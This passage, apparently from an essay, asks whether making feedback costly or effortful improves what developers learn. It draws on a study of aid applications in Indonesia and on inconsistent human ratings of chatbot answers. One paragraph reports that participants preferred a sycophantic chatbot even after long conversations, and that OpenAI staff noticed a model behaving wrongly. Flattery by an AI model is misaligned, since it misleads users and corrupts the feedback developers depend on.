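The result also depends on what applications are compared with. Officials in the comparison villages tested only about a third of families and missed many of the poor. Alatas and colleagues estimated that, compared with testing everyone, requiring applications would still have kept out more of the rich but would probably have excluded somewhat more of the very poor. By analogy, a demanding feedback channel might reach people a developer's usual surveys miss, but represent them less well than asking everyone would.

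Requiring extra effort can even cost poor applicants more than richer ones, measured in money. Suppose a poor applicant who earns $1 an hour walks to the site, while a richer one who earns $4 an hour takes a bus for a flat fare. Another kilometre takes the walker 15 minutes, worth 25 cents, and the bus passenger 3 minutes, worth 20 cents. In an earlier version of the paper, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) add that stigma or a lack of information may also deter the poor. They considered whether the same monetary cost might deter poor families more because each dollar matters more to them, but found no sign in their model that this explained who applied.

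### Does effort make people think?

The slow slider in the ferry game and quadratic voting both demanded more of people than simpler formats did, and both gave better information. A defender of costly feedback could argue from this that effort improves people's judgement, but neither result shows that, because each format may have worked for other reasons.

Examples from Ghafouri and colleagues suggest which errors more thought could correct. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. Four looked like carelessness or confusion, as when a person gave a middling score to a chatbot that had only repeated the question. In another 14, the score seemed to depend on which consideration came to mind. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced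 on one occasion and evasive on the other. A person who thought longer might have weighed both considerations each time.

In 25 of the remaining cases, the researchers saw no plausible basis for a stable preference. Thinking harder about a routine greeting would probably not create one. These classifications rely on interpretation, but the researchers also report that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks.

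More involvement doesn't necessarily protect people from flattery either. The participants who discussed their own conflicts for eight turns put in far more effort than someone tapping a thumbs-up, but they still preferred the sycophantic chatbot. OpenAI staff who spent a long time with the new model noticed that something was wrong. But they were experienced model designers who knew how the company wanted it to behave, so their expertise may have mattered more than their effort. Some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy.

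Any benefit also depends on what the effort involves. Comparing two answers carefully might improve a person's judgement, but travelling further to a registration site gives them nothing new to consider. Even when the effort is useful, carers find it harder to spare the time than retired people do, unless the developer pays them for it.
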